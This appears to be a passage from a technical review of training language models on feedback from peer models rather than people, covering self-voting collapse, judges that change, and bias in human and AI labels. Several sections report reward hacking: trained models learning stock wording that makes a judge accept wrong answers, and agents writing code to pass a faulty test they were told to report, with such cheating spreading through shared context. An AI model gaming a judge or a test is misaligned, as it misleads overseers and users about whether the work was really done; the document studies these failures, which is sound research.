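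In Kohli's data, the panel's vote was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 items, and at least one judge dissented on about 251 of these. Checking every disagreement would catch about 90% of the errors, but it would mean checking 681 items. With only two judges, there are fewer disagreements to check and more errors go undetected. In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, a second model's disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes.

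The remaining 29 errors in Kohli's data were unanimous, so a rule that checks only disagreements would miss them. They would enter training as the labels with the highest apparent confidence. Finding such errors requires an outside check on a random sample of the unanimous items. Checking 100 of the 319 would turn up about nine mistakes, enough to show a developer that the models share errors and to suggest what kind, though most of the remaining mistakes would still enter training.

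## What happens when the loop is repeated and the judges change too

After one round of peer training, both the models that answer the prompts and the models that judge the answers have changed, even if the prompts stay the same. If the average score rises from 7 to 8 between rounds, the answers may be better or the judges may be more lenient. Scoring both rounds with the original judges would rule out a change in leniency, but the score could still rise only because the answers had moved closer to what those judges overrate.

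In the earlier example of Mercury and Venus, one round of training on the wrong label left three models answering Venus 69% of the time and the fourth 33%. If each round starts from a new reference model, the updates stay the same size, and after three rounds the figures are 83% and 53%. The fourth model, which was usually right at the start, now gives the wrong answer more often than not, and would probably prefer that answer as a judge too. Agreement within the pool has risen in every round, as it would have if Venus had been correct.

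Later rounds may also give the models less to learn from, since SPARTA's models wrote increasingly similar answers and Panel-of-Peers' printed averages began to flatten by the third round.

### Self-voting improves, then collapses

The clearest record of a long run comes from a model trained on its own feedback. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems, using labels from a vote among 32 of its own solutions to each problem. Every training step used a new vote, so the labels changed along with the model.

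They trained separately on three sets of problems and tested on three others. With each training set, peak accuracy was about double the untrained model's. For two of the sets, the peak matched that of training with correct answers. On the third and largest, DAPO, with 17,398 problems, self-voting at first did about as well as training with correct answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse. Its peak was about 75% of the final score from training with correct answers, and that score was still improving when training ended.

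The reward did not reveal this failure. It jumped just as accuracy collapsed, because the model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. The reward depends on agreement, so thirty-two identical answers all earn the full amount. At the same point, the model's token probabilities moved sharply away from those of the original model. A developer can monitor that shift without labels, although improvement can also cause a large shift.

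*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single prompt, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. The collapse on DAPO went further, since one answer took over across different prompts. That collapse did not happen when Shafayat and colleagues trained on just the 30 problems of one AIME competition. The model soon settled on one answer for each problem, so all its attempts at a problem earned the same reward and training stopped changing the model. This may partly explain why Zuo and colleagues' self-voting, which trained on small test sets, held up over ten passes.

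Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies. They could tell when to stop training using correct answers for just 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse and brought accuracy close to that of training on the full set with correct answers. This worked even when they picked the easy problems without labels, by the size of the majority.

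They also collected all the votes from the untrained model in advance and never updated them. Training was then stable, and accuracy was about as good as with new votes at every step. This weakens the case for repeating the loop, because the later votes came from a better model but brought no clear benefit and made the collapse possible.

Newer methods try to detect problems in the votes themselves. For example, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), TTRL-Guard looks for signs that correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

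### Rewarding whatever makes a judge answer "Yes"

A judge can assess text that has no final answer to vote on. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, gave a judge a problem and a solution, asked "Is the answer correct?", and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. With several judges or several questions, the reward is a weighted sum of logarithms:

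$$r = \sum_{j,k} v_j\, w_k \log P_{jk}.$$

Here $P_{jk}$ measures how likely judge $j$ is to give the desired answer to question $k$, and the researchers choose the weights $v_j$ and $w_k$ in advance. The model being trained writes six solutions to each problem. A variant of GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base used its current weights to judge its own solutions to GSM8K problems, so the judge changed at every update. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost the same as in a run that used correct answers.

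The starting figure badly understates what the model could do. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a study of another self-training method, measured the same untrained model at 87.0% on GSM8K, allowing solutions of up to 4,096 tokens and checking answers flexibly. Rentschler and Roberts limited solutions to 512 tokens in training and accepted only a number in a special box at the end. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from finishing within the token limit and using the required format, which a judge can teach without knowing much maths.

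Rentschler and Roberts then kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy eventually fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic. They repeated the final answer many times and used phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". This wording made the judge more likely to answer "Yes" to a wrong solution.

The changing judge doesn't seem to have caused the drop in accuracy. In the shorter runs, a frozen copy of the model worked about as well as the updated one, and accuracy also began to fall with two other frozen judges, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B. The researchers also tried a panel of four judges, the current model and frozen versions of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The panel's average reward was smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model learned to use wording that most of the judges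 accepted. This is strong evidence that adding judges doesn't make prolonged training safe, even when they come from different developers.

Showing the judge a few correct answers helped much more. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge could see the answers to 10% of the problems, and fell only slightly when it could see 1%, or about 75 of the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K.

The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few were enough. Suppose a stock phrase raises the probability of "Yes" for a wrong solution from 90% to 95%. That adds 0.05 to the reward. If the judge can see the correct answer, the probability for the same wrong solution might be 0.1%, which makes the reward 6.9 lower than for a correct one. Even if the judge sees the answer to only one problem in a hundred, this lowers the average reward by 0.07, more than the phrase adds on the rest.

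The labelled problems were also the same kind as the unlabelled ones, so a trick that failed on the labelled problems would have been a bad strategy for the rest. A pool that trains on essays, legal questions and code would probably need some outside checks in each area.

### Teaching the judge from new and old answers

A fixed judge can also become out of date as the answers it assesses drift away from those it was trained on. It can be trained further, but using its own verdicts as labels mostly reinforces its existing preferences. Two methods instead base the labels on how the answers were produced.

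In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), Shi, Huang and colleagues alternate between training Llama-3-8B-Instruct and training a ready-made reward model of the same size. The reward model first ranks five answers to each prompt, and Llama trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. The old and new versions of Llama then answer another set of prompts, and the reward model trains on pairs in which the new version's answer counts as better. They also mix in some pairs labelled by the original reward model, to keep the updated one from losing what it had learned.

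Most of these labels are right if Llama has really improved, but if it has only learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, training the reward model on these labels reinforces those mistakes. To prevent this, the program discards pairs in which the old answer scores higher by more than a standard deviation, and it keeps a new version of Llama only if it beats the previous one on at least 60% of 2,000 prompts. However, both checks rely on the existing reward model, so answers that exploit it would pass both.

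The main comparison is with repeated DPO, which kept the original reward model throughout. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Updates to Llama | Fixed reward model (%) | Mutual-Taught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| One | 33.6 | 38.4 |
| Two | 43.4 | 54.1 |
| Three | 47.2 | – |

Mutual-Taught finished 6.9 points ahead with one fewer update. But it was already 4.8 points ahead after the first update, when both methods had used the same original reward model. The runs had different learning rates, and Mutual-Taught chose among several saved checkpoints, so part of its final lead probably didn't come from updating the reward model.

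A cleaner test used each version of the reward model to train a different model, Mistral-7B, for a single round. Mistral-7B's win rate was 42.0% with the original reward model, 45.5% with the reward model updated once and 46.8% with it updated twice. Only the reward model changed, so the updates evidently raised the win rate by up to 4.8 points.

The reward model's accuracy also rose on RewardBench, which has its own labels, from 84.7% to 87.0%, just above GPT-4o's 86.7%. Almost all of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy went from 86.4% to 95.7%. The other three categories ended within about a point of where they started.

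Shi and colleagues repeated the whole procedure once and saw further gains. They restarted both models from their original weights and used the trained versions only to produce better data, which should limit how far mistakes build up over the rounds. They warn that the models may still over-optimise if the procedure is repeated indefinitely.

### Judge labels that don't use the judge's scores

In J-Zero, a challenger writes tasks that a solver is likely to do badly on, the solver learns to answer them, and a judge scores the answers. In the main runs, the challenger and solver started as copies of one Qwen3 base model, with either 4 or 8 billion parameters. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had already learned from a large set of preferences, so the method's "zero data" refers only to the training that came afterwards.

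The judge trains on two kinds of pairs of answers. In the first, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer well. In the second, the challenger splits a task into a few smaller ones, the solver does each, and the challenger combines the results. This combined answer counts as better than the one the solver wrote in a single attempt. In one example, the challenger split planning a family trip to Paris into choosing transport, hotels, activities and restaurants, and laying out the schedule.

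These labels can still be wrong, even though they can't repeat the judge's mistakes. Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers in every pair. It agreed with 87.9% of the first kind of label in the first round and about 66% later, as the tasks got harder. It agreed with only 21.1% of the second kind in the first round and less than half until the fourth, but roughly 70–80% later. Training used equal numbers of both kinds, so Claude agreed with only about 55% of the first-round labels overall.

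That is barely better than chance, yet the judge improved over the full run. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, an independent test, rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. The largest gain, from 85.1% to 89.9%, was on pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style. The judge therefore became less biased toward polished answers. If the loop were reinforcing a shared preference for elaborate answers, that bias would have grown. The bad early labels probably did little harm because the judge was already accurate and trained for only eight small steps per round.

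The table shows average scores for the 4-billion-parameter solver. R-Zero and G-Zero are earlier methods that also generate their own tasks. R-Zero rewards majority answers, and G-Zero trains on pairs built from the challenger's hints.

| | Tests with checkable answers | Open-ended writing |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
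| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Updating the judge accounts for about a sixth of J-Zero's gain on checkable answers and two fifths of its gain on open-ended writing. With a frozen judge, J-Zero did almost as well for three rounds and then stopped improving, while the full method was still improving in the tenth. The two earlier methods peaked in the second round. Updating the votes added nothing in Shafayat and colleagues' tests, so the benefit of updating J-Zero's judge seems to depend on where the new labels come from.

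Some of the open-ended gain may be specific to the starting model. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as both challenger and solver, J-Zero gained 1.9 points on questions with checkable answers and only 0.4 on open-ended writing. The Qwen models were base models without chat training, so they could gain more just by learning to answer like an assistant. Chu and colleagues also used the benchmark scores to decide when to stop each run and which checkpoint to keep, so anyone without such scores would need another way to compare rounds.

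### Two models that train on each other's output

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) show in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* that when two models train on each other's output, more human selection of the training data can fail to make a model better aligned with what people want. In earlier theory, more selection does improve alignment when a single model trains on its own output.

In every round, each model trains on a mixture of real data, unfiltered model output and model output that people have selected, in shares $\lambda_R$, $\lambda_S$ and $\lambda_H$ that add up to one. Some of the output comes from the other model. When people choose among several samples, they pick each one with probability proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is its reward. This extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options.

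The first result is that repeated training brings both models to a single stable point if real data makes up more than a threshold share $\tau$, between 0 and 1, of both models' training data. Above this threshold, the difference in alignment between this system and one trained only on real data grows at most in proportion to the share of synthetic data. There is no general figure for $\tau$, such as 20%, because it depends on how strongly the models respond to changes in their data.

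Most peer loops use no real answers, so this guarantee doesn't cover them. They could still work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The analysis also assumes that models learn to reproduce their training data, which is closer to imitation than to DPO or GRPO.

The second result describes what happens at the stable point when people select more of the first model's data. If $J$ is that model's alignment, the effect is

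$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \lambda_H} = \frac{1}{1-\lambda_H}\,\langle \nabla J,\ S\,d\rangle.$$

Here $d$ is the direction in which the selected data pushes the model, and $\nabla J$ is the direction that would improve its alignment fastest. The matrix $S$ accounts for all the feedback through the other model, and it can turn $d$ into a harmful direction even if $d$ is helpful on its own. Self-influence is the effect of selection on the model's own alignment. Cross-influence is the effect on the other model's alignment, and its formula has an extra matrix that converts a change in the first model into a change in the second.

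Suppose that two numbers describe a model's writing, accuracy and detail, and its users care only about accuracy. People select answers that are somewhat more accurate and a lot shorter, which adds 1 to accuracy and takes 2 from detail in each round. A second model learns from this output and passes back half of each change. Since text with less detail also tends to lose accuracy, and the reverse, it passes back 0.4 of each change to the other feature as well. The first model's next values are then

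$$\text{accuracy} = 1 + 0.5 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.4 \times \text{detail},$$
$$\text{detail} = -2 + 0.4 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.5 \times \text{detail}.$$

Accuracy starts at zero, rises to 1, then falls to 0.7, 0.31 and −0.05, and eventually settles at −3.3. This happens even though people favoured accurate answers every time. A test after the first round would have shown an improvement.

The paper's own worked example shows the same reversal, but its calculation wrongly assumes that the models settle at a stable point. With the printed numbers, each pass through the two models multiplies part of any deviation from that point by −1.64, so the models would move further away from it. The reversal doesn't depend on this error, since it also occurs with the numbers above, for which the models do converge.

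In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave two models that generate small images opposite preferences, one for warm colours and one for cool colours. In each round, they added 2,000 selected images to the first model's 8,000 training images, which raised the selected share from 50% to 60%. The extra selection improved the first model's alignment when at most 30% of its synthetic images came from the other model, but worsened it in a setting where that share was higher.

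This may not apply directly to peer tuning. The theorems require the training loss to be strongly convex, or shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and a neural network's loss does not have that shape. The colour preferences were deliberately opposed, and Zhang and colleagues describe the experiments as stress tests and existence proofs. Peers in a pool usually train towards the same goal, so they should conflict less.

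The one test on language models did not show selection backfiring. Two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one for summarising long articles and one for paraphrasing short texts, were each trained only on the other's data. Their scores on their own tasks barely changed, but each improved, by its own measure, on the other's inputs. Training models on each other's data can therefore change behaviour that the usual tests on their own tasks don't cover.

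### Cheating that spreads without any training

Models can also influence one another without any change to their weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents (models that use tools to complete a task) working on programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code would fail. Vaid told the agents to report any faulty test and forbade them from writing code just to pass it. Agents in teams could open a shared file of their teammates' code, where an automatic check had marked each entry as accepted or rejected.

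When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

All the models had fixed weights, so the cheating spread entirely through context, the text an agent reads while it works. Most of the effect disappeared when that context was removed. When agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A change to the weights would have carried over to every later conversation. Vaid leaves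 open whether training on accepted cheats would cause lasting misbehaviour.

DPO makes a rejected answer less likely, but a rejected cheat in the context still shows the next agent how to pass the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

Some peer methods use both context and training. In Peer-Predictive Self-Training, for example, models read one another's answers before writing their own and then train on the results. A mistake could spread through context first and then enter the weights, though nobody has yet measured how much this happens. In Vaid's experiments, a later note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

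## How peer labels differ from human labels

A human label is evidence of what at least one person wants, whereas a peer's label is a prediction of what people want, learned largely from text and ratings that people produced earlier. The two look the same in the training data. The peer's prediction can be more reliable than a tired rater's choice, but it can also be wrong in the same way on every prompt.

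Model labels are much cheaper than human labels. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that comparing two summaries would cost $0.06 with GPT-4, including a second pass with the summaries in reverse order, and $0.67 with a commercial labelling service. At those prices, labelling the 92,000 pairs in their summary dataset would cost about $5,500 with the model and $62,000 with people. The human figure excludes the cost of training raters, and experts charge more. A small peer costs less to run than GPT-4 did, although using a pool adds the cost of training its other members.

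Human labels stay fixed while the model changes, so after a few rounds of training they apply to answers the model no longer writes. Peers can label new answers in every round, but training changes the peers too.

### A comparison that people judged

The best-known direct comparison is still by Lee and colleagues. They tuned PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, using a reward model trained on either human labels or labels from PaLM 2 L. PaLM 2 L is much larger, so the AI labeller was a teacher rather than a peer. People then ranked the outputs without knowing which model had written them.

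Lee and colleagues also ran two versions in which the labeller was another PaLM 2 XS. In one, they trained a reward model on its labels, as before. In the other, the labeller itself scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training, with no reward model. The table shows how often people preferred each trained model's output to that of the baseline, a PaLM 2 XS without preference training. The last column gives the estimated rate if both outputs had been the same length.

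| Source of the feedback | Win rate over the baseline (%) | Adjusted for length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Summaries of Reddit posts* | | |
| People | 73 | 61 |
| PaLM 2 L | 71 | 59 |
| PaLM 2 XS, through a reward model | 68 | 59 |
| PaLM 2 XS, scoring directly | 74 | 65 |
| *Helpful dialogue* | | |
| People | 64 | 61 |
| PaLM 2 L | 63 | 61 |
| PaLM 2 XS, scoring directly | 66 | – |

People preferred the model trained on the teacher's labels to the one trained on human labels in 50% of head-to-head comparisons for summaries and 52% for dialogue, so the two were about equal. When the task was answering potentially harmful requests, people rated 88% of answers harmless from the model trained on the teacher's labels, 76% from the one trained on human labels and 64% from the baseline. People rated these answers only for harmlessness, so a model that refused every request would also have scored well.

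The rows for PaLM 2 XS come closest to a test of peer labels. PaLM 2 XS agreed with the human label on 62.7% of summary pairs, while PaLM 2 L agreed on 78.0%. Two people agree on about 73–77% of such pairs. But the model trained on PaLM 2 XS's labels did only slightly worse, and the difference disappeared after the adjustment for length. When PaLM 2 XS scored answers directly, the model trained on its scores did at least as well against the baseline as the one trained on human labels.

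That is encouraging for peers, but Lee and colleagues never compared either of these models directly with the one trained on human labels. The length adjustment is also rough. In another of their experiments, a model trained on human labels beat the baseline 67% of the time after the adjustment, compared with 61% in the table, so a lead of four points may mean little. They also used a language model's verdicts to help choose which checkpoint of each trained model people would see. If those verdicts differed systematically from the human raters' preferences, this could have put the model trained on human labels at a disadvantage.

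### Random errors average out and systematic ones don't

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias". The difference matters more as the number of labels grows.

Suppose careful readers prefer the concise answer to a certain kind of question 80% of the time. If careless raters flip 30% of the labels at random, the concise answer still wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of them. A developer would need about nine times as many labels to be equally sure of the preference, but most labels would still favor the concise answer. Now suppose a model that favors detail labels the answers instead, and picks the concise one only 45% of the time. With 100 labels, the standard error is about 5 points, so the gap from an even split could easily be chance. With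 10,000, it is 0.5 points, and the model's bias would look like strong evidence that people want more detail.

Human raters have systematic biases too. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the teacher-trained model's win rate on summaries fell from 71% to 59% after the adjustment for length. Part of that drop probably reflects a liking for length itself, though longer summaries may also have covered more of the post. Raters can also reward an answer that flatters them or argues persuasively for something false. If most raters share a bias, hiring more of them entrenches it, just as extra labels from one model entrench that model's bias. Human labels are therefore fallible evidence about quality.

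Much of the error in model labels appears to be systematic. Lee and colleagues asked PaLM 2 L to reason about each pair several times and averaged the verdicts. Averaging 16 samples instead of 4 changed its agreement with people by at most 0.4 points, and both versions did worse than a single answer without random sampling. If most of the errors were random, the extra samples should have removed some of them.

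The smaller labeller, PaLM 2 XS, had an obvious position bias. When the researchers swapped the order of two summaries, it chose the same position both times in 56% of cases, nearly always the second. PaLM 2 L did this in 18% of cases and usually chose the first. Researchers who know about this bias can cancel it by averaging a labeller's preferences over both orders.

Some of the small model's other errors seem to have been random. The reward model trained on its labels matched human preferences 66.4% of the time, slightly more often than the labels themselves did. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, but the difference is consistent with training having averaged out some of the noise. This averaging may also help explain how such poor labels produced a good summariser.

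Judges can also disagree systematically. In Liu and colleagues' training runs with rubrics, the program left out 25% of answers because GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model disagreed too much on their scores. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher score in 99.6% of those cases, whereas random errors would have split them about evenly. Its leniency varied from answer to answer. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which would have cancelled the leniency only if it had been the same for every answer. For example, one rubric required the answer to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden, and GPT-4o-mini scored an answer that argued the opposite far higher than the DeepSeek model did.

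Removing random errors alone brings a modest benefit. Liu and colleagues, who measured how often judges contradict themselves in cycles, also built a filter that removes the verdicts causing those cycles. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered verdicts scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, up from 49.1 before training. Using Elo ratings to combine the same kind of verdicts gave a score of 52.0. The filter can't remove a consistent bias, because such a bias produces no cycles.

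### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

Simply pooling human and model labels didn't help Lee and colleagues, although a mixture could be better than either if people and models make different kinds of error. They trained one reward model on both sets of labels, and the resulting summariser beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. In a direct comparison, people liked the two summarisers equally.

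Later methods choose which pairs people should label. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after training on a given mixture of human and AI labels. They then sent each pair to a person or a language model according to the mixture with the best predicted result. The approach tries to use a limited number of human labels where a person's judgement makes the most difference.

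Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for the model's probable mistakes instead. A general-purpose language model first labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. The program then ranks the pairs by the gap

$$\Delta = \hat r(\text{chosen}) - \hat r(\text{rejected}).$$

A large positive gap means the label fits what the reward model has learned, so the program keeps it. A gap near or below zero means the label is unusual or the pair is hard to judge. People relabel some of these pairs, and a new reward model trains on their corrections and the labels the program kept. If the gap is far below zero, the reward model scores the rejected response much higher than the preferred one, and the program can reverse the label without human review.

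Xu and colleagues tested this on summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data. After several rounds, the labels were about as accurate as full human labelling and took 6–7% of the human effort. Models trained on these labels with DPO did better than models trained on the fully human-labelled data. This is plausible because fitting a reward model smooths out some of the human raters' random errors.

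The method is better at finding labels that break the labeller's usual pattern than at finding errors in the pattern itself. Suppose the first labeller nearly always prefers the longer answer. The reward model learns this preference, so wrong labels that favour long answers get large gaps and count as reliable. The few pairs where the labeller rightly chose a short answer fall to the bottom of the ranking, where the program may reverse them. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample from the reliable end, but it contains less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 90 pairs in a set of 90,000. This check would reveal a labeller that had misunderstood the task, but people would probably mistake a bias that spoils one label in ten for ordinary disagreement.

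A different way to use a few human labels is to measure the model's bias and subtract it. Suppose the aim is to estimate how often people prefer the more detailed answer. Let $\bar a$ be the model's average over a large dataset, and let $\bar h$ and $\bar a'$ be the human and model averages on a small set that both have labelled. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar a + \lambda\,(\bar h - \bar a').$$

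With $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses the model's labels uncorrected. With $\lambda = 1$ it applies the full correction, which removes the bias on average but adds the random error of the small set. If the bias is $b$ and the correction has variance $v$, the expected squared error is about $(1-\lambda)^2b^2 + \lambda^2 v$, which is smallest at $\lambda = b^2/(b^2+v)$.

Suppose the model is off by 10 points and disagrees with people on 30% of pairs. With 400 shared labels, the correction has a standard error of 2.7 points, and the best $\lambda$ is 0.93. With 25 shared labels, the standard error is 10.8 points, so the full correction would be slightly worse than no correction. The best $\lambda$ is then 0.46, which reduces the typical error to 7.3 points.

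*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to preference training. Earlier methods of correcting biased labels become unreliable when human labels are scarce, so ABC-Align adjusts the strength of the correction during training. Frankel and colleagues report better results than those methods with reward models, DPO and GRPO. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) addresses a further problem, which arises when people and models have labelled answers from different sources. Any peer loop that relied on human labels from an earlier round would have this problem, because the correction might no longer fit the answers the pool now writes.

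### Two reward models that check human labels

Peers can also help without producing labels. In Collaborative Reward Modeling, which Zhang, Jing and colleagues describe in *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), people label the pairs and two reward models help each other select which labels to learn from. The paper cites consistency rates of only 60–70% among human annotators at Anthropic and NVIDIA, so human labels contain a lot of noise to filter out.

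For each batch of pairs, each reward model computes

$$M = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

the probability it gives to the human label under the Bradley–Terry model. It keeps the pairs with the highest values and passes them to the other model, which trains on them. If the developer thinks that 40% of the labels are wrong, each model keeps 60% of the batch. Training also moves from easy pairs to hard ones, so that the two models improve at a similar pace.

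The exchange matters because a model that filters its own training data tends to keep the pairs that confirm its existing mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested a version in which one model filtered its own data, and it did worse than the version with two models. This direct comparison favours peer feedback over self-feedback, though the second model also doubles the amount of training.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on Anthropic's human-labelled dialogues after flipping some labels at random. With 40% of labels flipped, the method reached 74.36% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 64.42% for a standard reward model. This 9.94-point gain is the paper's headline result. But the gain was larger without any added flips, at 11.1 points, because even then the standard model scored only 66.53%. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered the standard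 model's accuracy by only about two points, so most of the method's advantage must come from something other than removing the added flips. It could come from removing errors already in the data or from the order of the training pairs.

The added noise mattered more when Zhang and colleagues applied the same exchange to DPO, with two language models filtering each other's preference pairs. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with reference answers on three sets of prompts. Without added label flips, the average win rate was 65.3% for ordinary DPO and 69.7% for the two models. With 40% of labels flipped, they fell to 53.3% and 64.7%. Because GPT-4 was the judge, these results don't establish that people would see the same improvement.

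Random flips are also the easiest errors for such a filter to find, because they contradict the pattern in the remaining labels. If most raters had preferred flattering answers, both reward models would learn to score those answers higher. The filter would then tend to discard a label from the one rater who preferred a blunt and accurate answer, because it would look like noise. The labels that remained would still reflect human judgement, but they would lean further towards the majority's view.

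### Experts who revise the judge's rubric

In *VeriFine*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) use human judgements to rewrite the judge's instructions rather than to correct labels one at a time. Their main test trains an 8-billion-parameter driving model, which looks at camera images, explains what matters in the scene and proposes an action. The labels come from a teacher rather than a peer, since the judge is Claude Opus 5 with a written rubric. Claude takes about 21 seconds per answer, so they train a 2-billion-parameter model to copy its scores in 0.07 seconds and use this small model to supply the rewards for GRPO.

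The rubric asks five yes-or-no questions. Two concern the action: whether it follows the driving instruction and whether it is safe. Three concern the reasoning: whether it describes what is really visible, covers everything relevant and links it correctly to the action. The score is

$$s = 0.6A + 0.4C,$$

where $C$ is the share of the reasoning questions that the answer passes. $A$ is 0 if the action doesn't follow the instruction, 0.5 if it does but is unsafe, and 1 if it passes both. An unsafe action with perfect reasoning can therefore score 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7. In the version for indoor robots, any unsafe movement scores zero. Choices like these are judgements about what people want, and the judge applies them to every answer.

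Human experts first score a set of the driving model's answers. A software agent then proposes changes to the wording and examples in the rubric, and keeps those that bring the judge's scores closer to the experts'. When progress stalls, the agent shows the experts the cases where the scores still differ, along with the judge's explanations. The experts can correct the judge, clarify a criterion or change their earlier scores. A revised rubric must still work on cases from previous rounds.

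Letting experts change their minds after they read the judge's explanation makes sense if they overlooked a pedestrian, but it could also lead them to adopt the judge's mistakes. To guard against this, Zhou and colleagues had a separate group of annotators score the test cases without seeing the judge's scores, and then kept those labels fixed. On these cases, the revisions raised the correlation between Claude's scores and the human ones from 0.67 to 0.85.

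A fixed judge can go out of date, as the need for a second revision shows. The first version of the small judge correlated at 0.72 with human scores on mostly ordinary scenes, but at only 0.07 on difficult scenes that the driving model encountered after training, such as pedestrians stepping into the lane. After the revision, the correlation on difficult scenes was 0.74. The drop probably overstates the problem, since the researchers chose these scenes partly because the judge's scores differed from people's. Still, training with a judge can't fix the model's remaining failures if the judge's scores on them have almost no relation to human opinion.

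Zhou and colleagues trained a new driving model with each version of the judge, always from the same starting point. They chose the training scenes either at random or with the judge's help. The table shows the quality of each trained model's reasoning, scored out of 100.

| Judge that supplied the rewards | Scenes chosen at random | Scenes chosen with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 60.6 | 60.6 |
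| First version | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Second version | 65.3 | 70.6 |
| Third version | 68.5 | 71.6 |

The column for random scenes isolates the judge's effect as a source of rewards. The first version of the judge made the model slightly worse, and the two revisions together added almost 10 points. Calibrating the judge took only 612 scenes, so this improvement required little expert work. This fits the earlier finding that a judge with correct answers to a few problems can keep a whole training run stable.

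A judge model, rather than people, produced the scores in the table. It compares the driving model's reasoning with reference explanations that experts had checked, and it learned partly from scores that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave under a similar rubric. Some of the gain may therefore come from fitting the rubric better. The average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took hardly changed, falling from 2.14 metres to 2.12. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) points out that the judge assesses proposals and reasoning, not what happens when a vehicle carries out the proposals.

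Rewriting a rubric without the experts doesn't seem to have the same effect. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) took the clauses that a panel of language model judges disagreed about and clarified them using only the judges' outputs. The judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. An ambiguous clause can have several clear readings, and the judges' outputs don't show which one people intended.

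VeriFine and RLTHF both test ways of combining people with a separate labeller, but neither trains one copy of a model on peer labels and another on human labels for the same prompts. Panel-of-Peers beat training on reference answers, but it compared preference training with imitation. Lee and colleagues' experiment with a labeller of the same size comes closer than any of these to a direct comparison of peer and human labels.

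### Tasks that people judge poorly

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) notes that people struggle to evaluate complex behaviour from systems that surpass them. A rater with two minutes to compare two long legal analyses may choose the one that reads better. A pool of models can read both in full, check each citation against the documents and do the same for a hundred thousand other prompts. If the models' errors on such a task are mostly random, their labels could be more accurate than those of a hurried person, as well as cheaper.

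Human experts with model assistance may do better than either alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives two agreement rates for each way of labelling preference pairs. Language models alone reached 75% and 63%, and people without model tools reached 81% and 76%. When people guided the models and the program also retrieved relevant labelled examples, the rates were 93% and 84%. If the reference labels came from a similar process, they would favour the combined method, but the gap is large.

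The argument for keeping some human labels is that updating the models' weights changes the peer judges but not the standards of human raters. A model can still learn to exploit raters' weaknesses, but new raters or experts can examine its answers and notice the problem.

Some questions also have no single preference for a peer to predict. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a labelling process in which a senior expert settles individual disagreements, and persistent disagreement leads to changes in the instructions. Where experts still differ for good reasons, which the paper calls "reasonable pluralism", a larger group decides, and the result depends on who is in the group. If a pool of models labels the same item unanimously, it has at best predicted which side would win the vote, and its label doesn't show that some people would have disagreed.
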